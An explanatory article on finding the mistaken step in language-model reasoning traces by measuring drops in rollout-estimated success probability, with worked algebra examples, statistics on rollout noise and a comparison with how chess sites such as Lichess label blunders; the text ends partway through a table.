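# Locating mistakes in language-model reasoning by drops in estimated value

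## Value estimates, reasoning steps and three meanings of a mistake

Language models usually work on a hard problem by writing out their reasoning step by step, and one wrong step can spoil everything that follows. A wrong final answer shows that something failed, but not where. Chess websites find blunders in a finished game by using an engine, a program that rates positions, and marking the moves where the rating suddenly falls. Researchers have applied the same idea to language models by estimating the chance of a right answer after each step and blaming the step where that chance falls. Whether this finds the actual mistake is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "mistake" means.

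Suppose a model writes five steps to solve the equation 3(x + 4) − 2(x − 5) = 30, whose solution is x = 8. After each step, we let the model continue from that point eight separate times and count how many attempts end at x = 8. The counts in the table are invented.

| Step | What the model writes | Right answers out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (only the problem) | 7 |
| 1 | Expand both brackets, then collect terms. | 7 |
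| 2 | 3(x + 4) = 3x + 12 | 8 |
| 3 | −2(x − 5) = −2x − 10 | 0 |
| 4 | So x + 2 = 30. | 0 |
| 5 | x = 28 | 0 |

Step 3 contains a sign error; the last term should be +10. The count drops sharply at that step, where a careful reader would also locate the mistake. The drop and the reader's judgment may not match in other reasoning, so the method needs testing.

### Traces, rollouts and values

A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Researchers divide a trace into *steps*, often at line breaks, and the method they choose affects how much each step contains. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) merged neighbouring blocks of text until every step had at least 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a single step can contain several claims that a mathematician would check separately.

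A *prefix* is the problem plus the trace up to a given step. A *rollout* is a new continuation sampled from a prefix. The *value* of a prefix is the probability that a given model continuing from it will reach a correct result. The share of rollouts that succeed is an estimate of this probability. If $V_t$ is the value after step $t$, the *value drop* at that step is $V_{t-1} - V_t$. Step 3 above has an estimated drop of 1.0. Step 2 has an estimated drop of −0.125, so the estimate rose, but a difference of one rollout in eight could easily be due to chance.

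The same definitions work for agents, models that act through tools such as a command line. For an agent, a step is an action and what the environment returns. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) define the value of the steps so far as the probability that the agent still completes the task within its remaining budget of steps.

A value depends on the text and on the *completer*, the model that produces the rollouts. The completer need not be the model that wrote the trace. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) ran a 7-billion-parameter completer eight times per step on solutions that included some from a 13-billion-parameter model. A stronger completer might notice and correct the wrong sign in step 3 of the example, so the count there would no longer be zero.

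An *outcome label* records only whether the final answer is right, while a *process label* rates a single step. A *process reward model* (PRM) is trained to score every step, and what the score means depends on the labels used in training. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI had people mark about 800,000 steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and the PRM learned to predict correctness. Wang and colleagues replaced the people with rollouts. In the version they used for training, a step counts as good if at least one of its eight rollouts reaches the right answer. A high score from the first PRM therefore means that the reasoning is probably sound so far, while a high score from the second means that it can probably still succeed. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object to rollout labels because they measure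 whether what comes after a step succeeds, not whether the step is correct.

A chess engine's evaluation is also a forecast of success, but the engine produces it by searching through its own moves and the opponent's best replies and scoring the positions it reaches. The evaluation is therefore based on the best play the engine can find, while rollouts sample what a model typically does. According to the documentation of Stockfish, the engine behind many analysis websites, an advantage of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning, calibrated on games that Stockfish played against itself. The engine outputs only evaluations and a best move, and the websites add the word "blunder". Lichess, for instance, converts the evaluation into a winning chance and compares it before and after each move, because the older measure, centipawn loss, means little once a game is already won or lost. According to Lichess,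 a chess move can only keep or reduce the winning chances, whereas a good reasoning step can raise the value.

### First false step, largest drop, point of no return

"The mistake" in a failed trace can refer to three places:

- The *first false step* is the earliest step that a careful reader would mark as wrong.
- The *largest-drop step* is the step $t$ with the greatest $V_{t-1} - V_t$.
- The *point of no return* is the earliest step from which the value stays near zero to the end of the trace.

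In the algebra example, step 3 is the mistake in all three senses, but the three senses can point to different steps. Suppose a model has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 20 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The right answer is 98. The counts in this example are also invented.

| Step | What the model writes | Right answers out of 8 | Value drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (only the problem) | 7 | |
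| 1 | The multiples of 3 are 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18, with sum 63. | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | The multiples of 5 are 5, 10, 15 and 20, and none of them is on the first list. | 6 | 0.125 |
| 3 | These add up to 50. | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 63 + 50 = 113 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | That is ten numbers with an average of 11.3, which is plausible. | 0 | 0.25 |
| 6 | The answer is 113. | 0 | 0 |

Step 2 is the first false step, since 15 is on both lists. Most continuations later subtract the repeated 15, so the value barely changes. The arithmetic in step 4 is correct, but the value falls by half because the trace now states a total that counts 15 twice. Two in eight continuations still correct the error after step 4. None do after the reassuring check in step 5, so step 5 is the point of no return.

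To correct the text, someone should rewrite step 2, which contains the false claim. If they only want a right answer, they could leave that claim in place, restart the model after step 3, and succeed about three times in four. Wang and colleagues' rule would label steps 1 to 4 as good and step 5 as the first bad one, so on this trace it misses the false claim and marks the step after which the model no longer reaches the right answer.

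Part of the difference comes from the definitions. Jia and colleagues define correctness for prefixes, so once a prefix contains a logical error, every longer prefix contains it too. But the value can recover completely after a false step.

The point of no return also needs a threshold. Subhnil and colleagues set it at a success rate of 0.1. Shen and colleagues set it at 0.15 and require more evidence, running up to 24 rollouts until the upper confidence bound on the value falls below the threshold. This caution is reasonable because a model that succeeds 31% of the time will still fail all eight of eight rollouts about 5% of the time. Zero successes in eight rollouts, as in the tables above, is therefore weak evidence that a trace is unrecoverable. Some failed traces have no point of no return partway through. Subhnil and colleagues call these a "capability gap" when the model had almost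 no chance from the start, and a "near miss" when every prefix they tested was still recoverable but the final answer was wrong.

Published labels often blend these targets. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) asked annotators to find the first "major mistake", meaning a step where the information is incorrect or after which nobody could reach the right solution without undoing that step. The first condition describes a false step, and the second describes something close to a point of no return. In *My FAULT* (2026), a study of training agents with step-level blame, the judge looks for the earliest step whose correction would most likely have turned the failure into a success. This criterion is about values, but the judge applies it by reading. Labels collected under these two definitions can disagree without either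 set being wrong.

### ProcessBench

Most tests of error-finding in mathematics use a benchmark that targets the first false step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,400 model-written solutions, and for each one a system must name the earliest step that contains an error or answer that there is none. Of these solutions, 400 are to problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), and 1,000 each are to problems from MATH (competition problems), OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both at Olympiad level). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Because these models placed line breaks so differently, Zheng and colleagues had another model redivide each solution into logically complete steps.

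One of the cases asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. Its third step falsely asserts that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and the remaining steps follow from that to n = 28, when the right answer is 152. The label is the third step. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error because later steps may be valid deductions from a false premise, and it is debatable whether those count as errors.

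Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked the errors, looking for wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications. Three of them read each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed on the same step. The team discarded about 30% of the material because no three annotators agreed. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that the team kept, the first three readers agreed only 47.8% of the time. The benchmark therefore favours mistakes that experts can agree on, and methods probably score somewhat higher on it than they would on messier cases. The solutions are also short, averaging between five and nine steps.

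Half of the 3,400 solutions have a right final answer, but 521 of those 1,700 contain a false step. The share rises with difficulty, from 3.5% on GSM8K to 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These cases are difficult for any method that looks for a collapse in value, because the solution recovers from any drop in its chance of success that the false step causes.

The benchmark's main score is called F1. It combines a system's accuracy on flawed solutions, where only the exact step counts, with its accuracy on correct solutions, where the system must report no error. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

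$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A system that scores 30% on flawed solutions and 90% on correct ones gets an F1 of 2 × 30 × 90 / 120 = 45, well below the ordinary average of 60, because the formula gives more weight to the lower score. A system that always answers "no error" scores 100% on correct solutions and 0% on flawed ones, so its F1 is 0. The PRM from *Math-Shepherd* came close to the first example on the GSM8K part, with 32.4% on flawed solutions and 91.7% on correct ones, for an F1 of 47.9.

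### Who needs the location

People who train models want to locate mistakes because an outcome label judges only the run as a whole. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training methods distribute credit and blame, gives the example of a long agent run in which a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Lightman and colleagues note that in mathematics, outcome and process labels carry the same information about a correct solution, but process labels also locate the first mistake in an incorrect one. However, step-level blame does not always fall on the step a reader would choose. In *My FAULT*, the most heavily penalized step was exactly the one the judge chose in 82 of 300 failed runs.

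Debugging an agent requires finding the cause of a failure, which Shen and colleagues distinguish from its symptom. The symptom is where the failure becomes visible, for example as an error message or a failing test. The cause may lie many steps earlier, where the agent misread a file or adopted a wrong diagnosis. If so, a controller that restarts the agent at the symptom restarts it too late. Human labels are of limited help in finding the cause. The annotation guideline in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a study of systems in which several agents work together, allows "some subjectivity" and tells annotators to pick one responsible agent even when none makes an obvious mistake. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that no label from reading a finished transcript can separate a cause of failure from something that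 merely occurs alongside it, and that someone has to rerun the agent from an intermediate step to tell them apart.

A referee checking a proof needs to find the false line itself, whatever the model's chances of success were before and after it. For example, in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on unsolved mathematics problems and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the two others depended. Rollouts are also harder to use on open problems, because counting successes requires grading every continuation and an open problem has no answer key. A proof checker or another mathematician would have to do the grading.

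## What a drop in value implies, and what it does not

Chess has a notion of value that does not depend on who is playing. Ernst Zermelo showed in 1913 that every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, count a move as an error if it worsens this result for the player who makes it. From the mover's point of view, the perfect-play value $W$ of a position $s$ is the value of the best move in it:

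$$W(s) = \max_a W(s_a)$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. It follows that no move can improve the mover's value, at least one legal move preserves it, and every fall is an error. In a lost position there is nothing left to lose, so Anderson and colleagues excluded those positions from their study.

One side can do better than the other in human games even from positions that an engine rates as equal. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, took 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish rates within a tenth of a pawn of equal. They had appeared 16.1 million times in a month of online games, and Park compared the results with what the players' ratings predicted. Many positions favoured one side, typically by about two percentage points, and they tended to favour the same side when Park repeated the measurement on a separate set of accounts. The cause may be the positions or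 the kind of player who chooses them, since nobody assigned the openings at random. Either way, a player can move from a position that people tend to win to one that they tend to lose without any change in the engine's rating. Anderson and colleagues mention a similar "softer" kind of blunder, a move that keeps the draw but gives the opponent an easier time, but set it aside.

### Why perfect play does not carry over to reasoning

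A language model's value is always of the softer kind, because it depends on what an imperfect model tends to do next. It might seem better to define a perfect-play value for reasoning too, but that value would be useless. A chess player cannot take back a move, whereas a model can write that an earlier line was wrong and start again. Given enough room, a perfect reasoner would reach the right answer from any prefix. Every prefix would have value 1, and no step would ever show a drop, however false it was. (Agents are a partial exception, since they can delete a file they need or use up their budget of steps.)

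Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, make the same point about very strong completers. If a completer can succeed from anywhere, it succeeds equally often before and after a step that merely restates the question, so the values cannot separate useful steps from useless ones. A very weak completer fails from almost everywhere, so its values also barely change from step to step. Drops are informative only when the completer is good enough to succeed sometimes and weak enough that a mistake lowers its success rate.

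*SCAN* (2025), a study of rollout labels, gives a common explanation for their errors, which is that the completer itself makes mistakes. This explains why valid steps are labelled wrong when a weak completer fails to reach the right answer from them. A stronger completer causes fewer of these errors, but it also repairs more false steps, which are then labelled correct.

### What the drop measures

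In reinforcement learning, the *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the decision-maker would do on average in the same situation. Setlur and colleagues apply this to reasoning by treating the prefix as the situation and the next step as the action. Adding a step to a text has only one possible result, the longer text, so the value of taking step $t$ is simply $V_t$. The average over all the steps that the model might have written instead is $V_{t-1}$, because rollouts from the earlier prefix take those steps in exactly their usual proportions. The advantage is therefore

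$$A_t = V_t - V_{t-1},$$

which is the value drop with its sign reversed. A drop of 0.3 means that this step left the model 0.3 worse off than its own typical next step would have. Nothing in the definition refers to whether the step is true. For agents, Shen and colleagues point out that the identity needs a deterministic environment. If a test passes or fails at random, the drop also contains the luck of that one run.

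The drops along a trace have a fixed total. Write $Y$ for the outcome, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let the last value be the outcome itself. When we add up all the drops, every value in between cancels:

$$(V_0 - V_1) + (V_1 - V_2) + \dots + (V_{T-1} - V_T) = V_0 - Y$$

On a failed trace the drops add up to the starting value, and Shen and colleagues use this to assign each step a share of the responsibility for the failure. The total does not depend on how many steps were false. If a model usually solves a problem 90% of the time, a failed attempt must lose 0.9, even if its steps look sound until the end. On a problem the model solves 5% of the time, the total is only 0.05, so even the worst mistake in the trace may cause only a small drop. The loss can also fall on the answer line, as when a trace still has a value of 0.6 just before the model writes a wrong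 answer and loses the remaining 0.6 there.

Values also have no tendency to rise or fall from one step to the next. Suppose a prefix has value 0.6. Three times in four the model continues by route A, which leads to a value of 0.7, and otherwise by route B, which leads to 0.3. The average is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, the value it started from. This holds at every step, because the chance of success now is the average of the chances after each possible next step:

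$$V_{t-1} = \mathbb{E}[V_t \mid \text{prefix up to } t-1]$$

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trains models to produce scores that behave this way, and warns that such a score reflects the expected final outcome, not the quality of the text so far.

Zero expected change does not mean that values stay still. If some possible steps raise the value, others must lower it, and both routes in the example could be perfectly valid. One can even calculate how much movement to expect. The changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so the expected sum of their squares equals the variance of the outcome:

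$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t (V_t - V_{t-1})^2\right] = V_0(1 - V_0)$$

If the value starts at 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.25. Spread evenly over 20 steps, this gives a typical (root-mean-square) change of about 0.11 per step, even if the value is measured perfectly and no step is false.

Someone who looks only at failed traces will see a downward slope anyway. In the example, route B accounts for 25% of all traces but 44% of the failed ones, and the average value after the step among failed traces is 0.525, down from 0.6. Correct traces show the opposite. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, prove that the average value over correct traces never falls from one point to the next. Their proof uses Bayes' rule: knowing that a trace ended well makes it more likely that the model took one of the better steps. For a single step the size of the effect is

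$$\mathbb{E}[V_t \mid \text{prefix}, Y=1] = V_{t-1} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V_t \mid \text{prefix})}{V_{t-1}},$$

or 0.6 + 0.03/0.6 = 0.65 in the example.

Value is much less orderly along individual correct traces. Bachmann and colleagues measured it with 128 rollouts per point on problems from AIME 2024, a hard high-school math competition. Across six models, value rose more or less steadily in only 15% to 45% of correct traces, and it dropped sharply in 5% to 41%. These results are compatible with their theorem, which is about the average over many correct traces and allows any one of them to dip. Bachmann and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as going against the theorem.

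All these identities assume that the rollouts come from the model that wrote the trace, with the same settings. They fail when one model completes another's work, as in *Math-Shepherd*, and can also fail when only the settings differ. Subhnil and colleagues included in every batch one rollout in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and they capped rollouts at 4,096 tokens although the original traces had a budget of about 16,000. Their estimates therefore don't exactly measure the success rate of the process that produced the traces.

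### A false step without a drop, and a drop at a valid step

Suppose two numbers have sum 5 and product 3, and the task is to find the sum of their cubes. The answer is 80. The values below are invented, and we assume they are exact.

| Step | What the model writes | Correct? | Value | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (only the problem) | | 0.80 | |
| 1 | The numbers x and y are the roots of t² − 5t + 3 = 0. | Yes | 0.80 | 0 |
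| 2 | Both roots are greater than 1. | No | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3 | So x = (5 + √13)/2 and y = (5 − √13)/2. | Yes | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 4 | x³ = 40 + 11√13 | Yes | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| 5 | y³ = 30 − 11√13 | No | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 6 | The sum of the cubes is 70. | No | 0 | 0.10 |

Step 2 is the first false step, since the smaller root is about 0.70, but the answer does not depend on it, so the value does not change. Step 3 is correct but has the largest drop, because it commits the model to cubing two expressions with square roots by hand, which this model gets wrong about two times in three. It could have used the identity x³ + y³ = (x + y)³ − 3xy(x + y) = 125 − 45, which it nearly always gets right. The error that produced the wrong answer is in step 5, where 40 became 30, and that step has the second-largest drop. The drops add up to 0.80, the total fall in value from start to finish.

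Both failures happen in practice. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated a value after every token and looked for sharp drops, which they call cliffs. One trace from a small Qwen model, on a problem from AIME 2025, has two cliffs, where the value falls from 0.69 to 0.34 and later from 0.44 to 0.16. Neither is at the arithmetic error, a miscalculated 443. The model then writes "But wait" and starts checking its arithmetic, and the value climbs to 0.80 on the way to a correct answer. Ko and colleagues found at least one cliff in 358 traces, and 32.4% of those traces ended with the right answer.

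Estimated value can drop at a valid step. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Microsoft searched solutions for tokens that sharply change the chance of success, to train a model on them, and notes that these tokens "often are not actual mistakes". In one example, the model has to clear the denominators in an equation. Multiplying both sides by each denominator is as valid as cross-multiplying, but the model is more likely to finish correctly if it cross-multiplies. It makes sense to discourage the riskier route in training, but it would be wrong to mark it as an error in the solution.

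Sometimes the value does drop at the error. In another trace from Ko and colleagues, the model has to factorise 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13, and writes a second 7 where the 3 should be. The value drops sharply at that 7. One would expect the method to work here, because the answer depends directly on the factor and the model rarely goes back to check it.

A false step can even raise the value. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or incorrect steps before it finds an answer. A model that tests a wrong guess and rejects it might be more likely to reach the right answer than if it had made no guess.

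### The value before the step or the best alternative

A drop compares a step with the model's average next step. One could instead compare it with the best step available:

$$\text{shortfall}_t = \max_a V(\text{prefix} + a) - V_t$$

The best alternative is at least as good as the average, so the shortfall is never smaller than the drop. In the example above, suppose that after step 2 the model takes the shortcut (value 0.95) three times in four and otherwise writes the quadratic formula (value 0.35), which gives an average of 0.80. The formula has a drop of 0.45 and a shortfall of 0.60, while the shortcut has a drop of −0.15 and a shortfall of zero.

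Chess sites compare each move with the best alternative. This takes little extra computation, because a position has only a few dozen legal moves and the engine already searches for the best one. The engine calculates the value before a move by assuming perfect play, so the drop in value equals the move's shortfall from the best alternative. In reasoning, the two can differ, because the value before a step is based on what the model usually does.

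Drops in value are good for finding where a model did worse than usual, but they rarely reveal the mistakes it usually makes. If a model makes a mistake with probability $q$, then a fraction $q$ of rollouts from just before the mistake will also make it, so the value at that point already reflects it. The drop can be at most $1 - q$. Suppose a model misreads a question in 95% of its attempts, and its value is 0.05 after misreading it but would be 0.95 after reading it correctly. Its value before the misreading is only 0.095, so the drop is 0.045, too small to detect with any practical number of rollouts, even though misreading the question leaves the value 0.90 lower than reading it correctly would.

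Rollout methods still tend to compare the value after a step with the value before it, rather than with the value of the best alternative step, mainly because this takes less compute. There are too many possible next steps to try them all, so estimating the best alternative means sampling some and running rollouts from each. Trying eight alternatives with eight rollouts each takes 64 rollouts per step instead of eight. Noise also biases the highest estimate upwards. If all eight alternatives have a true value of 0.5, the highest of the eight estimates will be about 0.75 on average, so an equally good step will seem about 0.25 worse than the best alternative.

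Some methods compare steps from the same prefix. *Advantage-Guided Gate* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds trees of alternative steps for questions about videos and trains a small module to prefer the branches that end well. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) trains a gate that accepts a proposed step or has the model generate another, and requires accepted steps to beat the average of fresh steps from the same prefix. That average is the value before the step, so the test still depends on whether the value drops. Comparing steps within one prefix does prevent a gate from scoring well just by telling easy problems from hard ones.

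### How large a drop chance alone produces

So far we have assumed exact values, but as *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) notes, repeating the rollouts could give a different count of successes. With $N$ rollouts, an estimate of a value $V$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{V(1-V)/N}$. At a value of 0.5, where the error is largest, this is about 0.18 for 8 rollouts and 0.09 for 32. A drop is the difference between two estimates, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or 0.25 for 8 rollouts and 0.125 for 32.

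Looking for the *largest* drop makes this worse, because the search picks out whichever error happened to be biggest. Take a trace of 20 steps on which the true value is 0.5 throughout, so that every drop is spurious:

| Rollouts per prefix | Standard error of one value | Standard error of a drop | Average largest spurious drop in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.125 | 0.24 |
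| 64 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 128 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

With 8 rollouts, there is a 56% chance that at least one step will show a drop of 0.5 or more from noise alone. Keeping the risk of any false alarm on this trace below 5% requires ignoring every drop smaller than 0.75 with 8 rollouts, or smaller than 0.375 with 32. The noise shrinks when the true value is near 0 or 1, so false alarms are most likely on problems that the model solves about half the time. Those are also the problems where the value can fall substantially during a failed trace and the method should be most useful.

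Halving the error in an estimated value takes four times as many rollouts. Bachmann and colleagues give a formula by which 32 rollouts after each of 20 steps generate about 320 times as much text as the original trace. Lin and colleagues give a worst-case guarantee for a single value, and their formula requires about 185 rollouts to be 95% sure that the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value.

The location of a drop can change when values are estimated again with a different number of rollouts. Subhnil and colleagues measured some traces twice this way. In the first measurement, 815 traces appeared to have a point of no return partway through. In the second, 84 of these fell into another category, mostly hopeless from the start. Shen and colleagues found the largest drop using few rollouts, then ran more at both ends of it. In 34 of 47 failed runs, the drop shrank enough that another became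 the largest. They also fit the estimated values with a curve that cannot rise, which removes many spurious drops but would hide a genuine recovery.

Ko and colleagues use a statistical test instead. With 64 rollouts per token, they accept a drop only if it exceeds 0.1 by at least 1.645 standard errors. This is stricter than a fixed cutoff of 0.1, but it limits the false alarm rate for each token separately, and a trace has hundreds of tokens. If the true value stayed at 0.5, chance would still produce a "cliff" at about one token in 300.

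In Ko and colleagues' results, between 9% and 48% of the cliffs, depending on the model, are at tokens to which the model had given a probability above 99%. By the bound on habitual moves, the true drop at such a token is at most 0.01, but an estimated drop must be at least 0.18 to pass their test. These cliffs are therefore probably noise, or else they result from a mismatch between how the model wrote the trace and how it produced the rollouts. Ko and colleagues found that training on them helped less than training on other cliffs. They attribute this to the model's near-certainty about the token, but noise would also explain it.

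Many of the other cliffs are real. Ko and colleagues sampled new continuations around the first cliff of each failed trace. On grade-school problems, one Llama model succeeded 60% of the time from just before the cliff and 23% of the time from just after it. New continuations are the right check because they were not used to choose the step.

Noise probably also causes some of the unsteadiness in correct traces. Bachmann and colleagues count a rise as steady if no drop exceeds 0.1, but at a value of 0.5, with 128 rollouts per estimate, 0.1 is only about 1.6 standard errors of the difference between two estimates.

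### When a prefix determines the point of no return

The value of a prefix depends only on that prefix, so one can estimate it while the model is still working. The point of no return also depends on what comes later. Subhnil and colleagues define it through the best value still to come on the trace:

$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

The point of no return is the first step at which $V^*_t$ is 0.1 or less. On a completed trace with known values, it is easy to find because it is the step after the last one whose value exceeds 0.1.

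Suppose someone has seen only the first ten steps of a trace, and the value is 0.3. In one failed continuation, the value falls to zero at step 11 and stays there. In another, the model detects a contradiction at step 14 and the value rises to 0.8, but a mistake at step 17 drops it to zero permanently. The point of no return is step 11 in the first continuation and step 17 in the second. Since both continuations share the same first ten steps, neither a reader nor a trained model could identify the right step from those ten alone.

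Subhnil and colleagues prove in general that, among traces that end wrong, a function of the prefix can return $V^*_t$ exactly if and only if $V^*_t$ has zero variance given the prefix, meaning that every failed continuation has the same best value to come. Likewise, the prefix determines the point of no return only if all failed continuations share it. Changing the training labels or loss function cannot remove this limit, because neither adds information to the prefix.

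The theorem rules out only exact answers, so a model could still estimate the average $V^*_t$ or say which step is most likely. It does not apply where the variance is zero, and Subhnil and colleagues did not measure the variance on real traces. The variance can be zero even when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a model has finished its useful reasoning and every further prefix has a value of 0.4 until it writes the answer. Nobody can predict whether the answer will be right, but the best value to come is 0.4 on every continuation. For this reason, Subhnil and colleagues do not use the theorem to explain why their probes of a model's internal states failed to locate the point of no return. One of those probes read the whole trace, a case the theorem does not cover.

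## How chess engines turn evaluation drops into error labels

To label a move, a chess website first has an engine evaluate the position before the move, assuming that both sides will play the best moves it can find. The engine then evaluates the position after the move. The website subtracts the second value from the first, both from the mover's point of view, and compares the loss with thresholds. A small loss gets no label, and larger losses make the move an inaccuracy, a mistake or a blunder.

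*Relative Accuracy in Chess Insights*, a discussion on the Lichess forum, describes a game in which Black was 0.81 pawns behind, moved a rook to g6 and was then 2.84 pawns behind. Black's evaluation fell by 2.84 − 0.81 = 2.03 pawns, or 203 centipawns, and Lichess labeled the move a blunder.

Kenneth Regan's *A Chess Firewall at Zero?* (2016) describes two ways to value the move a player chose. The engine can value every legal move in a single search, or it can value only the move it ranks best and then run a second search from the position after the player's move. The second method is faster, but the two searches can give inconsistent values, so some of the measured loss may come from that inconsistency rather than from the player's move.

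### From centipawns to winning chances

A loss in centipawns matters less once a game is decided, so websites convert evaluations into winning chances before they subtract. The usual conversion is a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

$$W(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-ac}}$$

Here $c$ is the evaluation in centipawns, and the coefficient $a$ sets how steep the curve is. According to *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), an essay on chess engines and human choice, players' average score from positions with a given engine value follows this curve almost perfectly, with a draw counted as half a win. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025), show the same shape in more than 100,000 positions from games between strong club players, rated about 2000. In that sample the curve levels off near 2.5% and 97.5%, because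 players who are far behind sometimes avoid losing.

With a coefficient of 0.004, which Lichess used for years, two losses of 300 centipawns look very different:

| Before the move | After the move | Winning chance before | Winning chance after | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +900 | +600 | 97.3% | 91.7% | 5.7 |
| +100 | −200 | 59.9% | 31.0% | 28.9 |

Both moves divide the odds of winning by the same factor, $e^{1.2}$ or about 3.3, as any loss of 300 centipawns does on this logistic curve. The first move lowers the odds from 37:1 to 11:1, and the second from 1.5:1 to 0.45:1. The slope of the curve is $aW(1-W)$, so losing one centipawn lowers the chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points in an equal position and by about 0.01 at +900.

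*London Calling* (2018), an essay on Regan's statistical model of chess players, gives an example of the same effect. A slip that would halve a player's chances in a balanced position might lower the chances of a player who is well ahead only from 90% to 85%. The effect is weaker on the logistic curve, where the same slip would lower the 90% chance to 75%. Halving an even chance divides the odds by three, and dividing odds of 9 to 1 by three gives 3 to 1.

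The value of a reasoning prefix is already a probability, so it needs no conversion. A drop in value corresponds to a loss of winning chances in chess, while centipawn loss corresponds to a change in log-odds. The choice of scale can change which step has the largest drop. A fall from 0.50 to 0.30 is larger in probability than a fall from 0.15 to 0.01, but the first divides the odds by 2.3 and the second by 17. Probabilities are more practical when rollouts are few, because zero successes in eight rollouts gives estimated odds of zero, and any fall to zero is infinite on the log-odds scale.

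### Whose winning chances

Lichess originally set its coefficient by hand. The developer who replaced that value describes the work in *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022). He started from the 87 million games played on the site in June 2022 and kept only slower games in which both players were rated at least 2300, which left 75,000 data points. The Lichess documentation now gives the coefficient as 0.00368208. On this slightly flatter curve, the two moves in the table produce drops of 6.4 and 26.7 points.

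The right coefficient depends on how strong the players are. In *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018), Regan shows that the curve gets steeper as players get stronger, because stronger players are better at turning an advantage into a win. Duolingo's *Engineering Game Review*, which explains how the company's chess course labels moves, gives the example of an extra bishop. A grandmaster who has one will win, while a beginner's chances are still close to even. Changing the coefficient in the table from 0.004 to 0.002 would make the two moves look much more alike. The fall from +100 to −200 would be a loss of 15 points instead of 29, and the fall from +900 to +600 would be a loss of 9 instead of 6.

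Regan considers three ways to choose the curve and finds a problem with each. The engine's own curve describes play that no human can match. A curve for the player's own rating is circular if the purpose is to estimate that rating. A fixed curve for a middling player is arbitrary. Lichess uses a fixed curve, and *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* found that this curve underestimates how often grandmasters win from good positions.

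Different curves can give very different expected scores for the same evaluation. At +1.00, the Lichess curve gives 59%, while Stockfish's calibration against itself gives 75% if all the games it doesn't win are draws. Choosing the curve is like choosing the completer for rollouts.

The engine's centipawn scale can also change. A Stockfish update listed in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) refitted the displayed centipawn values without changing how the engine plays. If a website keeps its old curve after such an update, the same move can cross a threshold it did not cross before.

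### Where a blunder begins

The Lichess thresholds are easy to misread. A participant in the forum discussion *What is the difference between blunders, mistakes and inaccuracies in chess mean?* quotes the site's code, which computes

$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{-0.004c}} - 1$$

and calls a move an inaccuracy if this number falls by 0.1, a mistake if it falls by 0.2 and a blunder if it falls by 0.3. The formula runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. That scale is two units long, so a fall of 0.1 is 5 percentage points of winning chance, and the three thresholds are 5, 10 and 15 points. The Lichess documentation, however, expresses winning chances from 0 to 100%, and a reader who combines the two gets 10, 20 and 30 points.

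*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) and *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), two recent papers on language models and chess, make this combination by reporting 10, 20 and 30 points as the Lichess thresholds. Some Lichess users report the same thresholds, including a past contributor to the site's code in the forum discussion *bug zero inaccuracies evaluation despite blunder*.

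Moves that Lichess has actually labelled support the lower figures. In *Relative Accuracy in Chess Insights*, a user converted the evaluations around several moves with the site's own formula:

| Points lost | Label from Lichess | Label if the thresholds were 10, 20 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | none | none |
| 5.7 | inaccuracy | none |
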